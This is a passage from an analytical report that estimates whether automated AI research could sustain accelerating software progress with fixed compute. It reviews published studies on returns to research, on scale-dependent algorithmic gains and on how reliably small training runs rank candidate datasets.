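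The growth formula also allows a check on Davidson's reply that near-frontier experiments have become rarer without slowing progress. If software has grown at a steady rate, the rise in research input must have just offset the growing difficulty of ideas, so

λ/β = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research input

The answer depends on what counts as research input. The table assumes that software efficiency triples every year while staff grows 2.3-fold and chips grow 3.3-fold, which are among the figures that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collect from other studies. It shows what the left side of the growth condition would be for a laboratory whose chips then stop growing. One column weights labour and compute equally, and the other gives compute two-thirds of the weight.

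| What compute contributes to research | Equal weights | Compute weighted at two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Experiments at a fixed level of capability, which better software makes cheaper | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Near-frontier experiments, whose number has stayed the same | 1.29 | 1.29 |

The near-frontier objection supports sustained acceleration. If only near-frontier experiments count and their number has not grown, growth in research labour must account for all past progress, and automated researchers could continue it. If their number has fallen, the figure is higher still. The stronger objection is that past progress relied on a rapid rise in ordinary compute, which would stop if the number of chips were fixed. Experiments that need less compute only partly answer this objection, because researchers were already benefiting from them while the number of chips grew,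 so they raise the figure but not above 1.

None of these figures is a good estimate. The staff growth rate is OpenAI's, but many people outside the company contributed ideas to the software it uses. If the wider field grew more slowly than OpenAI's staff, true returns are higher. The figures also describe AI research as a whole, since nobody has comparable growth rates for data curation or scaffolding alone.

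### Estimates of the returns to research

Most published estimates compare software progress with the number of researchers and correct for compute afterwards. Eth and Davidson report central estimates from Epoch AI of 1.4 for computer vision (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They raise their own best guess to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out improvements in post-training and most new capabilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 to account for constant hardware.

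Where the figure falls in that range depends on the kind of research. Eth and Davidson expect it to be near the bottom if progress needs large experiments, and higher if prompting and scaffolding can achieve a lot. They suggest that a laboratory short of compute could shift to these methods and to fine-tuning, which generally need little compute, but they don't measure the returns to research in those areas.

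Davidson and Houlden make similar corrections one at a time in their model for Forethought:

| Step | Returns after the step |
|---|---|
| Start from training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Double it, because more efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Add improvements in post-training | 4 |
| Reduce it, because compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Reduce it, because researchers no longer get new, larger scales of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
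| Reduce it, because returns worsen before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

They treat 1.2 as the middle of a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and think it about 60% likely that progress would accelerate after full automation. These figures already include the weight on labour, so the threshold for acceleration is 1. At their central values, each doubling of software would take only about 3% less time than the last. After a thousandfold improvement, growth would be only 41% faster than at the start, ignoring physical limits. Most of the early speed in their model comes from the initial jump in labour.

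Davidson and Houlden cut their estimate of returns from 4 to 3 to account for constant experimental compute, which seems too small a cut. If compute had grown as fast as the number of researchers, the growth formula would multiply the returns by a, which they set at 0.5 elsewhere in the model. That would cut the figure from 4 to 2 and leave a final result of about 0.8. They justify the smaller cut by arguing that the number of near-frontier experiments has not risen and that post-training needs less compute, so their expectation of acceleration depends on both claims. They also limit the gain from post-training to a factor of 1.45, partly because returns might diminish sharply while the base model stays the same.

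A larger weight on compute makes acceleration less likely. If a laboratory divides its budget to get the most research, each input's share of spending equals its weight in the formula. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries were around a third of the cost of training models, which suggests a weight of about two-thirds on compute. Holding compute fixed then cuts estimated returns to a third. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates as 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision, which would fall to 0.63 and 0.42.

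But spending shares describe the average project and may be a poor guide to a reorganised laboratory. Davidson and Houlden report that researchers interviewed for the AI 2027 forecast thought having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by 40%. If λ is 0.6, that implies a weight on compute of about 0.37. This is weak evidence too, because the researchers were guessing about a change they had not experienced.

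### Experiments that could settle the weights

A laboratory could measure these weights directly by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress, as Tom Cunningham and colleagues propose in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Since this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

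The answers would give a and λ, because doubling the researchers multiplies progress by 2^(aλ) and doubling both inputs multiplies it by 2^λ. In the invented example, doubling the researchers would speed up progress by about 39% in the light direction and 13% in the heavy one. The laboratory would have to repeat the experiment in each research area, because an average across all projects could hide this difference.

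Measuring how fast ideas run out would take a longer record of effort and results than randomised budgets would provide. Randomised budgets also would not show whether experiments that use little compute are informative. To test that, researchers could collect methods that looked good in small training runs and try them at several larger sizes, though few organisations have the compute to test the largest. Researchers could also change the training data while keeping the algorithm fixed, and vice versa, to find out how much of past software progress came from data.

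### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the strength of the loop from recent data. They multiply the returns to research by how much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable, and by how much capability increases as software improves. Progress can sustain its own acceleration if the product is above 1.

They assume that returns to research are about 1 and measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of training raises the index by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, researchers' productivity would have to rise by at least 15% per point, so each doubling of efficiency would have to roughly double research effort. Engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up suggest a rise of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so each doubling would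 raise research effort by only about half. The loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself.

The 9% figure has been rising, and it is based on engineers' own reports of their productivity. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. They considered the effect of more capable models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical and thinks the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong.

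Cunningham and colleagues also show how AI could speed up one part of development without sustaining overall progress. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute needed to build a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total compute by 45%, and even making it infinitely efficient reduces the total by only half. They call this a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates and then stalls because of the part that AI has not improved.

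This could easily happen to compute-light research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making inference more efficient, and least where it takes many, such as designing new architectures. Some improvements from compute-light research also have low limits. If the low-level code that runs on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

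Such a limit reduces how much a direction's own improvements add to research labour in the growth condition. If doubling the light direction's output raises the number of automated researchers by only about 41%, its score falls from 1.6 to 0.8. A direction that meets the growth condition on its own can therefore fail it when the laboratory needs other research to make use of its results, as in the two-direction model.

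### More researchers or more tasks

The growth condition so far treats better software as equivalent to more researchers, but a thousand copies of a system that cannot choose a good experiment may still be unable to choose one. Karthik Tadepalli addresses this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* by separating capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. Doing the same task better with the same compute counts as a gain in efficiency, though most people would call it a gain in capability.

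His model treats research tasks as complements, so the tasks that only people can do limit progress. At his central value for the elasticity, unlimited efficiency raises research output about sixfold if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90%. Capability gains alone also cannot sustain acceleration in the long run, because they spread the same computing power over more tasks without adding researchers. Sustained acceleration requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough.

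Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. On his assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. He estimates efficiency mainly from how fast the compute needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen. His central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a threshold of 1 for each. Both exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations, though he does not interpret this figure as the probability of an explosion. The return for efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

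The result for efficiency is fragile. One of the four estimates behind it counts only gains that do not depend on the scale of training, and on its own it would give returns of about 0.1. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, and returns of 1.07 are barely above the 1 needed for progress to sustain itself. If compute for experiments had grown as fast as staff and then stopped growing, a research direction that needs little compute, with a weight on labour of 0.8, would have returns of 0.86. Only a direction with a weight above 0.93 would have returns above 1.

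If efficiency is the limit, a laboratory should care whether its compute-light research improves efficiency or adds capability. Data curation can do either. A small model trained on a larger model's solutions might do the same research task at a tenth of the cost, which is an efficiency gain. Training on kinds of problems that no model could previously solve would add capability. Post-training can also do either. Practice on longer projects could enable agents to do new tasks, while better judgment on tasks they already attempt would count as an efficiency gain.

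Inference-time methods are riskier. If an agent must write 64 answers to complete a task it previously couldn't, its capability rises, but the laboratory can attempt only a sixty-fourth as many tasks on each chip. If the agent could already do the task, the method improves efficiency only when the better result is worth more than what the same compute would otherwise produce. Methods that make a model run faster, such as storing its numbers with less precision, let the same chips run more automated researchers, as long as quality doesn't fall.

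Interpretability's contribution is harder to predict. It could make a model cheaper to run by finding parts of the network that a task does not need, or let the model do new tasks by fixing its failures on long documents. By Tadepalli's estimates, the cheaper model would do more to sustain progress, even if the new ability attracted more attention.

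## Studies of past progress: how much of it needed large-scale training

Estimates of the returns to research attribute past improvements in software to researchers' work, but some of the measured gain may have come from using existing methods to train larger models. A laboratory whose supply of chips had stopped growing would not get that part of the gain, however many automated researchers it ran.

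### Measuring progress after the fact

Researchers usually measure software progress as the fall in training compute needed to reach a fixed score. If a model from 2020 took 10^23 operations to reach some score and a model from 2022 took 10^22, software improved tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. Researchers can estimate this by picking a score, finding the models that reached it and drawing a line through their training compute over time. They can also fit a statistical model of how performance depends on compute and date. Anson Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports their finding that the compute needed for fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

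Other estimates differ a lot. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI collected estimates whose error ranges run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and its author's best guess, including post-training, is about tenfold. Outsiders often don't know how much compute a model used, and the line-drawing method can be far off when it uses few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is a 240-million-fold improvement. Some of the statistical models assume that every laboratory had equally good software on a given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make one of the estimates up to nine times slower.

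The measure also captures little of post-training, because few companies publish how much compute they use for it. When a small model learns from a larger one's output, researchers normally count only the small model's compute. They also leave out compute used in the search for better methods, such as failed experiments. The measure misses methods that keep a very large training run from breaking down but save no compute in a run that would have worked anyway.

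*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that training compute for the top-scoring models in its data rose almost 5,000-fold over the same years, far more than the estimated gains from shared methods and company know-how. This growth makes it hard to tell whether an improvement came from a new method or from an old one used in a larger training run.

### Retraining old designs

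*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the two by experiment. It expresses each method's value as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would give the same improvement. It lets this gain vary with the size of the training run, whereas earlier work treated it as one number.

They began with a small Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which lets each word draw directly on the words before it. It had 3.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, retrained the model and measured the compute it needed to reach a fixed loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Every gain was below twofold:

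- 1.87-fold from a better placement of the step that keeps numbers inside the network in a stable range
- 1.67-fold from a better optimizer, the rule that adjusts the parameters
- 1.44-fold from a better way of encoding word order
- 1.17-fold from a newer activation function, which shapes each unit's output
- less than 5% from the schedule that sets how fast the model learns

The changes also helped less in combination than multiplying their separate gains would give. With the gain from replacing the LSTM (an older design that reads text one word at a time) with the Transformer included, the product is a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

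Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, but old and new versions of the Transformer improved at nearly the same rate. They found a second scale-dependent improvement by calculation. This was the move, around 2022, from the "Kaplan" rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data to the "Chinchilla" rule, which calls for more data. The table shows the results extrapolated to about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the compute of a notable model in 2023. Shares are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

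| Source of the gain | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Improvements treated as equally useful at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The last group includes a twofold gain, taken from other papers, for mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network for each word. Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. The gap could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, many small innovations, or errors in the extrapolation.

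A laboratory that never enlarged its runs would still have made a little over a third of the progress, even though the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 20-fold at 10^16 operations, which is 37% of the gain at 2023 compute on a logarithmic scale. The other 63% came from applying the same changes at greater scale.

However, the extrapolation is very long. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stopped short of 10^17 operations. If the difference between the two designs' rates of improvement is off by a quarter in either direction, the total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even when the curves are made to match the measured loss at 10^16 operations. Although the study is good evidence that scale mattered, it only weakly supports any particular multiplier.

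### Two loss curves that diverge

The fitted curves show how a gain can grow without any new idea. With C as the number of training operations:

LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Early Transformer loss = 1.9 + 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

No model can get its loss below 1.9, because text is partly unpredictable. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows because its exponent is larger.

| Training operations | LSTM loss | Transformer loss | Compute an LSTM would need to match the Transformer |
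|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 5.26 | 4.72 | 14× |
| 10^18 | 4.37 | 3.77 | 62× |
| 10^20 | 3.71 | 3.14 | 280× |
| 10^22 | 3.23 | 2.73 | 1,300× |

The last figure comes from the compute at which the LSTM's loss would be 2.73, which is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, or 1,300 times what the Transformer used. The difference in loss hardly changes from row to row, but each further reduction takes more compute than the last, so the same difference corresponds to a growing multiple of compute. If the Transformer had been 14 times as efficient at every size, the difference in loss at 10^22 operations would have shrunk to about 0.2.

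The formulas also imply that the curves cross at around 3 × 10^12 operations, and that the LSTM would be better below that point. Every run used to fit the formulas was far larger, so the crossing is only suggestive.

Suppose a laboratory adopted the Transformer at 10^18 operations and then made its training runs 10,000 times larger without finding anything new. Its software would seem to have improved another twentyfold relative to the LSTM, but not at all relative to the first Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar case, in which one series of mixture-of-experts models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not improve relative to ordinary Transformers. Extrapolating the 63% rate to a laboratory with fixed compute would therefore overestimate its progress.

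### Sorting advances by the compute they need

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), sorts individual advances by whether their benefit depends on compute. A compute-independent advance helps about equally at low and high compute. A compute-dependent advance helps a lot at high compute but helps little, or does harm, at low compute. Based mostly on published results, the compute-dependent group includes the Transformer (a 20- to 50-fold gain), mixture-of-experts (7- to 11-fold) and sparse attention, in which each word draws on only some of the earlier ones (about 5- to 7-fold). The compute-independent group includes layer normalization and rotary position encoding, each with a gain of about 1.7-fold.

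They then trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. A gain below 1 means the method wasted compute.

| Method | Group | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
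| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

FlashAttention is a faster way of doing the same arithmetic, and multi-query attention saves memory when a model runs.

The dependent methods did improve with size, as Sanderson and colleagues predicted. But the gains from the supposedly independent methods shrank too much for those methods to count as independent, and the combined gain roughly halved when the model a little more than doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to show whether it would keep shrinking. The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. Sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the baseline, 3.42 against 3.54, which under the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1, but the reported gain is below 1. The experiments did not compare the Transformer with an older design or test mixture-of-experts, so the claim about the largest advances depends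 on the reading of earlier papers.

Josephson (2025), one of the XLab researchers, concluded in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and that compute-dependent methods made up "perhaps ~99%" of the historical gain. The 99% looks too high. Multiplying the preprint's central estimates and using a logarithmic scale gives a compute-dependent share of about 88%. This matches the figure from Gundlach and colleagues, though partly by luck, since the two groups counted different methods.

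The word "develop" is a bigger problem, because the Transformer's inventors didn't need large training runs to find it or to show that it was much better than its rivals. The XLab estimate for the Transformer comes from translation models that used 3.3 × 10^18 and 2.3 × 10^19 operations. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, on one machine with eight chips. That is about 0.3% of the compute in a single notable training run of 2023. The Transformer did need large runs to deliver most of its value.

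### Better data or better algorithms

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which is nearly six years older. Epoch AI's author notes that the two designs don't differ enough to make that plausible. Scale-dependent methods could explain part of the gain. Better training data could explain another part, which would be more encouraging for a laboratory short of chips because data curation is one area it might move into.

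Epoch AI's argument that better data drove progress comes largely from the researcher Beren Millidge. Developers have moved from raw web text to heavily filtered and often synthetic text that suits the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on data. The spending shows that companies value data, but not how much the data improves their models. Epoch AI's most striking example is DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one and kept 97% of its abilities with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute that trained the larger model. A laboratory at the frontier has no better model to learn from, so it can't count on similar savings. Some studies tried to exclude models trained this way and still found very fast progress. Epoch AI's author thinks data plays an important role but isn't convinced that its effects are large enough to explain the measured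 progress.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) provides a more direct test. Patel and Han trained models using combinations of recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10^19 operations per run, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one was worth a 3.7-fold increase.

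Making both kinds of improvement together gave a compute gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Patel and Han describe the two kinds as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the combined compute gain is only a third of the 44-fold gain that comes from multiplying the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined components. A laboratory that adds up the expected gains from its separate research directions may therefore overestimate its total progress.

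The 12-fold figure may not hold in large runs. A small model has little capacity and gains more from careful selection, while a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 operations in which most older web datasets were within threefold of one another, although the team behind the best new dataset claimed a tenfold gain. A factor of that size could account for most or all of the factor of 6.5 that Gundlach and colleagues left unexplained. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han used are also selections from the same collection of web pages, so the gains from better selection are limited.

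The evidence that data mattered more than model design is fairly good for small pre-training runs but much weaker at the frontier. It doesn't cover synthetic data, which Patel and Han left out. They also relay Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements in data look like work automated researchers could do by trial and error, training models on different selections of data and keeping whatever helps. Each trial takes compute, but the trials can be small if the ranking of datasets holds in larger runs.

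### What a labour-rich laboratory might have found

Epoch AI argues that the usual estimates of returns to research are too high because they credit research effort with gains that came from larger training runs. Correcting for this would lower λ/β in the growth condition. Epoch's higher estimate of the rate of software progress would raise the ratio. The author now considers a software explosion less likely than before but does not rule it out.

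But all this evidence comes from a time when compute was growing quickly. Gundlach and colleagues cite a figure of 4.1-fold a year for the growth in compute used by notable models. A researcher who expects a much bigger run next year has little reason to spend this year looking for methods that work best in small ones. Barnett found that the compute behind published innovations, excluding those that needed almost none, rose about 2.5-fold a year. Compute per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more. Perhaps newer ideas needed more compute, or perhaps researchers used more because they had it. Barnett expects that if compute were scarce, they would run smaller experiments, stop failing ones sooner and look for different kinds of innovation.

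An Epoch AI article asks why nobody has already found large gains that work at any scale, if they exist. The question has some force because many academic researchers have had plenty of ideas and few chips throughout this period. Barnett's catalogue credits academics with the AdamW optimizer, RMSNorm and FlashAttention, all of which leading models use. Gundlach and colleagues tested the first two against their immediate predecessors and found a negligible gain from AdamW and a 9% gain from RMSNorm. This record is roughly what one would expect if model design research that needs little compute produced useful but modest improvements. However, it is weak evidence of what a coordinated laboratory with hundreds of thousands of agents could find, and academics could rarely work on the data and post-training of the best models.

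Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that scale-dependence can also change the forecast in either direction. It uses an earlier version of the Gundlach study, which has higher figures than the current one. In that version, software efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, but would have risen only 155-fold if every run had stayed at 10^18 operations. It would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven, and almost all of the gain would have come from the switch to the Transformer. If the future resembles the past, a laboratory with fixed compute should expect slower efficiency gains than one whose compute grows.

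The future may not resemble the past, though, if different methods become useful at each level of compute. A laboratory that stopped adding chips today would stay at a level of compute where researchers have worked for only a year or two, so it might still have many methods left to find. Forethought also cites two studies that put the gain from mixture-of-experts at 7-fold and 20-fold and found that it grows with compute, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain. Even a familiar method may therefore help more at high compute than people thought. Nobody can count undiscovered methods, so this mostly widens the uncertainty.

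### What small tests would have missed

Small tests could have revealed the Transformer's advantage, which mostly answers the objection that abundant labour would not have helped because such tests would have missed the largest gains. At 10^16 operations the Transformer was already about 14 times as efficient as the LSTM. This was a bigger advantage than any other change in the study gave, so a small test would have ranked it first even while understating its eventual value about a hundredfold. Gundlach and colleagues could see the curves diverge in final experiments that took three days on eight older chips, though they knew in advance which two designs to compare. Sanderson and colleagues cite work on speech in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scales, so the result may depend on the task.

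The Chinchilla rule fits the objection much better. Under the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, switching to it from the Kaplan rule saves about 1% of compute at 10^19 operations, which ordinary noise would hide, but makes training 3.4 times as compute-efficient at 10^22. The Kaplan rule was wrong partly because it was extrapolated from small models, and the research that corrected it used about 10^23 operations by Barnett's estimate. Later researchers traced some of the error to details such as parameters left out of the original count, so more careful work on small models might have caught part of it.

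Small tests can also be misleading. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Agents that generate thousands of promising small results would add to the queue for large runs. Josephson responds that leading laboratories can learn a lot from medium-sized experiments on dozens or hundreds of modern chips. A laboratory with many chips can therefore check its ideas without a full-sized run, but it still needs compute for these experiments, which more labour doesn't supply.

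Reasoning training may be the hardest advance to test with little compute. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained about as much on some benchmarks as a tenfold increase in training compute would have given them. But reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if a model almost never succeeds. Reasoning training would probably have failed on a model the size of GPT-2, and researchers might reasonably have dropped the idea. Laboratories now have models capable enough for this method, so they can study variants of it without first training a larger model. If the next such method needs a better base model than any that exists, experiments on today's models could wrongly suggest that it has no value.

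## Experiments on data curation and post-training

In data curation, researchers can check directly whether small tests mislead by training small and larger models on the same candidate datasets and comparing how the datasets rank. Several groups have done this, and small tests are fairly reliable for most choices about data. They are less useful for reinforcement learning, where even a modest test takes thousands of chip-hours.

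### How researchers judge a dataset

Researchers can't easily judge the quality of a training dataset by reading it. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024) found that people's judgments of document quality helped little in choosing training text. Researchers instead train a small "proxy" model on each candidate dataset, keep everything else the same, and compare the models' scores.

Li and colleagues made this a standard test. They collected 240 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A researcher selects text from this pool, trains a model with a fixed recipe at one of five scales, and scores it on 53 tasks. Li and colleagues compared ten curation methods at four of the scales to check whether small runs predict larger ones. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean the small runs predicted the 6.9-billion-parameter results perfectly.

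| Model size (parameters) | Training operations | H100 chip-hours per run | Correlation with results at 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 2.0 × 10^19 | 26 | 0.84 |
| 1.4 billion | 2.4 × 10^20 | 240 | 0.96 |
| 2.8 billion | 9.4 × 10^20 | 740 | 0.98 |
| 6.9 billion | 5.7 × 10^21 | 3,700 | – |
| 6.9 billion, twice the text | 1.1 × 10^22 | 7,300 | not compared |

A 26-hour run therefore gives much of the information that a 3,700-hour run would. Ten methods is a small sample, though, and separating good methods from bad ones is easier than ranking the best few.

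### From raw web pages to training text

Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments, many of which tested a single step of data curation. Better software for extracting text from web pages raised the average score on 22 tasks by at least 2.5 points out of 100. By contrast, two good methods of deduplication, which removes repeated text, scored within 0.2 points of each other, so the team chose the one that was easier to run on huge collections.

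Quality classifiers made a bigger difference. A classifier is a small program trained to tell examples of good text from ordinary web text. The researchers used it to score every document and kept the top 10%. A simple classifier based on words and pairs of words worked better than prompting a language model to judge whether each document was useful. The choice of good examples mattered most. Using Wikipedia gave a score of 35.7, while a mix of instruction-and-answer data and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations gave 41.0. Few researchers would have guessed this, which suggests that more thinking cannot fully replace testing, even in research that needs little compute.

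A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the final dataset scored 6.6 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, than the previous best model trained on open data, and used 40% less training compute. It also performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B across the 53 tasks with 6.6 times less training compute, although the two models differed in more than their data.

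The steps also interact. Adding Wikipedia, books and code to a weakly filtered web dataset raised its score by 2.2 points, but adding them to the new dataset lowered the score by 1.2.

Mixture weights are the shares of training text that come from each source or topic. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe in *Olmix* how they set these shares for Olmo 3, an open family of models. They train a "swarm" of tiny models on different random mixtures, fit a formula that predicts scores from the shares, and solve for the best mixture. The swarm needs about three models for each source, so 64 sources take 195 models of 30 million parameters each. With the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, and 100 tokens per parameter, the swarm takes about 10^20 operations. That is a sixth of the compute for one of their test runs with a billion parameters. The best mixture reached the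 same score as the unweighted sources in a third of the training steps, so the search would save more compute in a single run than it used.

Thought can also replace compute when data sources change. Developers keep adding and revising sources, and repeating the full search for the best proportions each time takes a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues kept the old proportions among the unchanged sources and searched only over the rest. Over five updates, this took 74% fewer proxy runs than repeating the full search and kept 95% of the gain.

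### Synthetic rewriting

Filtering reduces the amount of text available for training. The filtered dataset from Li and colleagues contains about 3.8 trillion tokens, whereas under the Chinchilla rule a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on about 20 trillion. Synthetic rewriting increases the supply by using a language model to turn web pages into other formats, such as tutorials or maths problems.

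In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared ways of rewriting text for pretraining. For each one, they rewrote about 10.5 billion tokens, mixed them with original text and trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The model trained on the best filtered web dataset averaged 13.8 across 12 benchmarks, compared with 15.3 when pages were rewritten as maths problems and 14.8 when they were rewritten as tables. Most of the rewriting instructions from earlier work did no better than filtered text.

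A rewriting model with 1 billion parameters produced better training text than one with 27 billion, and larger rewriters gave little or no benefit even when the model being trained had 6.2 billion parameters. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so making a test dataset takes about 2 × 10^19 operations with the smaller rewriter and almost 6 × 10^20 with the larger one. The larger figure is nearly four times the compute used by the training run that tests the dataset. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, puts the useful minimum nearer 3 billion parameters, which is still small.

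Rewriting with a small model takes little compute, but it can only present existing knowledge in a form that is easier to learn from. If the text had to contain knowledge or reasoning that the source pages lacked, the quality of the generating model would matter again, and so would the compute needed to run it.

### Where small-run rankings hold and where they reverse

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested small runs on a larger set of choices. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 sizes and three random starting points. In about 80% of pairs of datasets, the one that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at a billion. The smaller runs take about 2% of the compute of the larger ones. Fitting curves through several small sizes did not predict the better dataset more accurately for the same compute.

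The result also depends on how researchers score the small models. A small model may get almost every question wrong whichever dataset it was trained on, which makes the datasets look equally bad. Magnusson and colleagues instead measured how much probability the model gave to the right answer. On some benchmarks, including two for coding, this let them predict more than 80% of choices between datasets with 0.01% of the target compute. Other benchmarks were hard to predict with small models of any size.

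A proxy model can be too small to be reliable. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that changes in training data affect models similarly across a 175-fold difference in size, but that models 370 times smaller than the target predict these effects poorly. Chen and colleagues found that models with 15 million parameters ranked data mixtures well for a target model with a billion parameters, while models with 1 million were unreliable.

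A more awkward problem is that a small change in training settings can reverse the ranking. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a dataset with a more strictly deduplicated version of itself. The original gave better results at one common learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model), but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one. A laboratory tunes the settings of its final run to the dataset it chose, so a ranking made at one fixed setting may not hold in that run.

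Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with an approximation for how one training step changes the loss:

change in loss ≈ −η × alignment + (η²/2) × curvature

Here η (eta) is the learning rate. Alignment measures how well the data pushes the model towards the goal, and curvature measures how much a large step overshoots. When η is very small, the curvature term almost vanishes and the ranking of datasets depends almost entirely on alignment. The researchers therefore trained the proxies with learning rates far below normal. Across 23 datasets, the correlation between the proxies' ranking and the one produced by larger, individually tuned models rose from below 0.75 to above 0.92.

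This improvement doesn't increase the compute needed for each test, but Wang and colleagues used more than 20,000 training runs to establish it. Their largest models had only about a billion parameters.

A better test is very useful to a laboratory with many ideas. Suppose the true quality of candidate datasets follows a bell curve, agents propose candidates at random from it, and the laboratory tests each one in a 26-hour run and picks the one that scores highest. The table shows the expected true quality of the chosen dataset, in standard deviations above the average candidate.

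| Candidates tested | Search compute (H100-hours) | Quality if the correlation is 0.75 | Quality if it is 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,600 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 26,000 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 260,000 | 2.9 | 3.5 |

Testing a hundred times as many candidates uses a hundred times the compute and improves the result by only about half. Raising the correlation improves the result almost as much as testing ten times as many candidates. So agents that only produce more datasets to test would soon make data curation compute-heavy. They would help more by improving the tests, or by discarding weak candidates before anyone trains a model on them.

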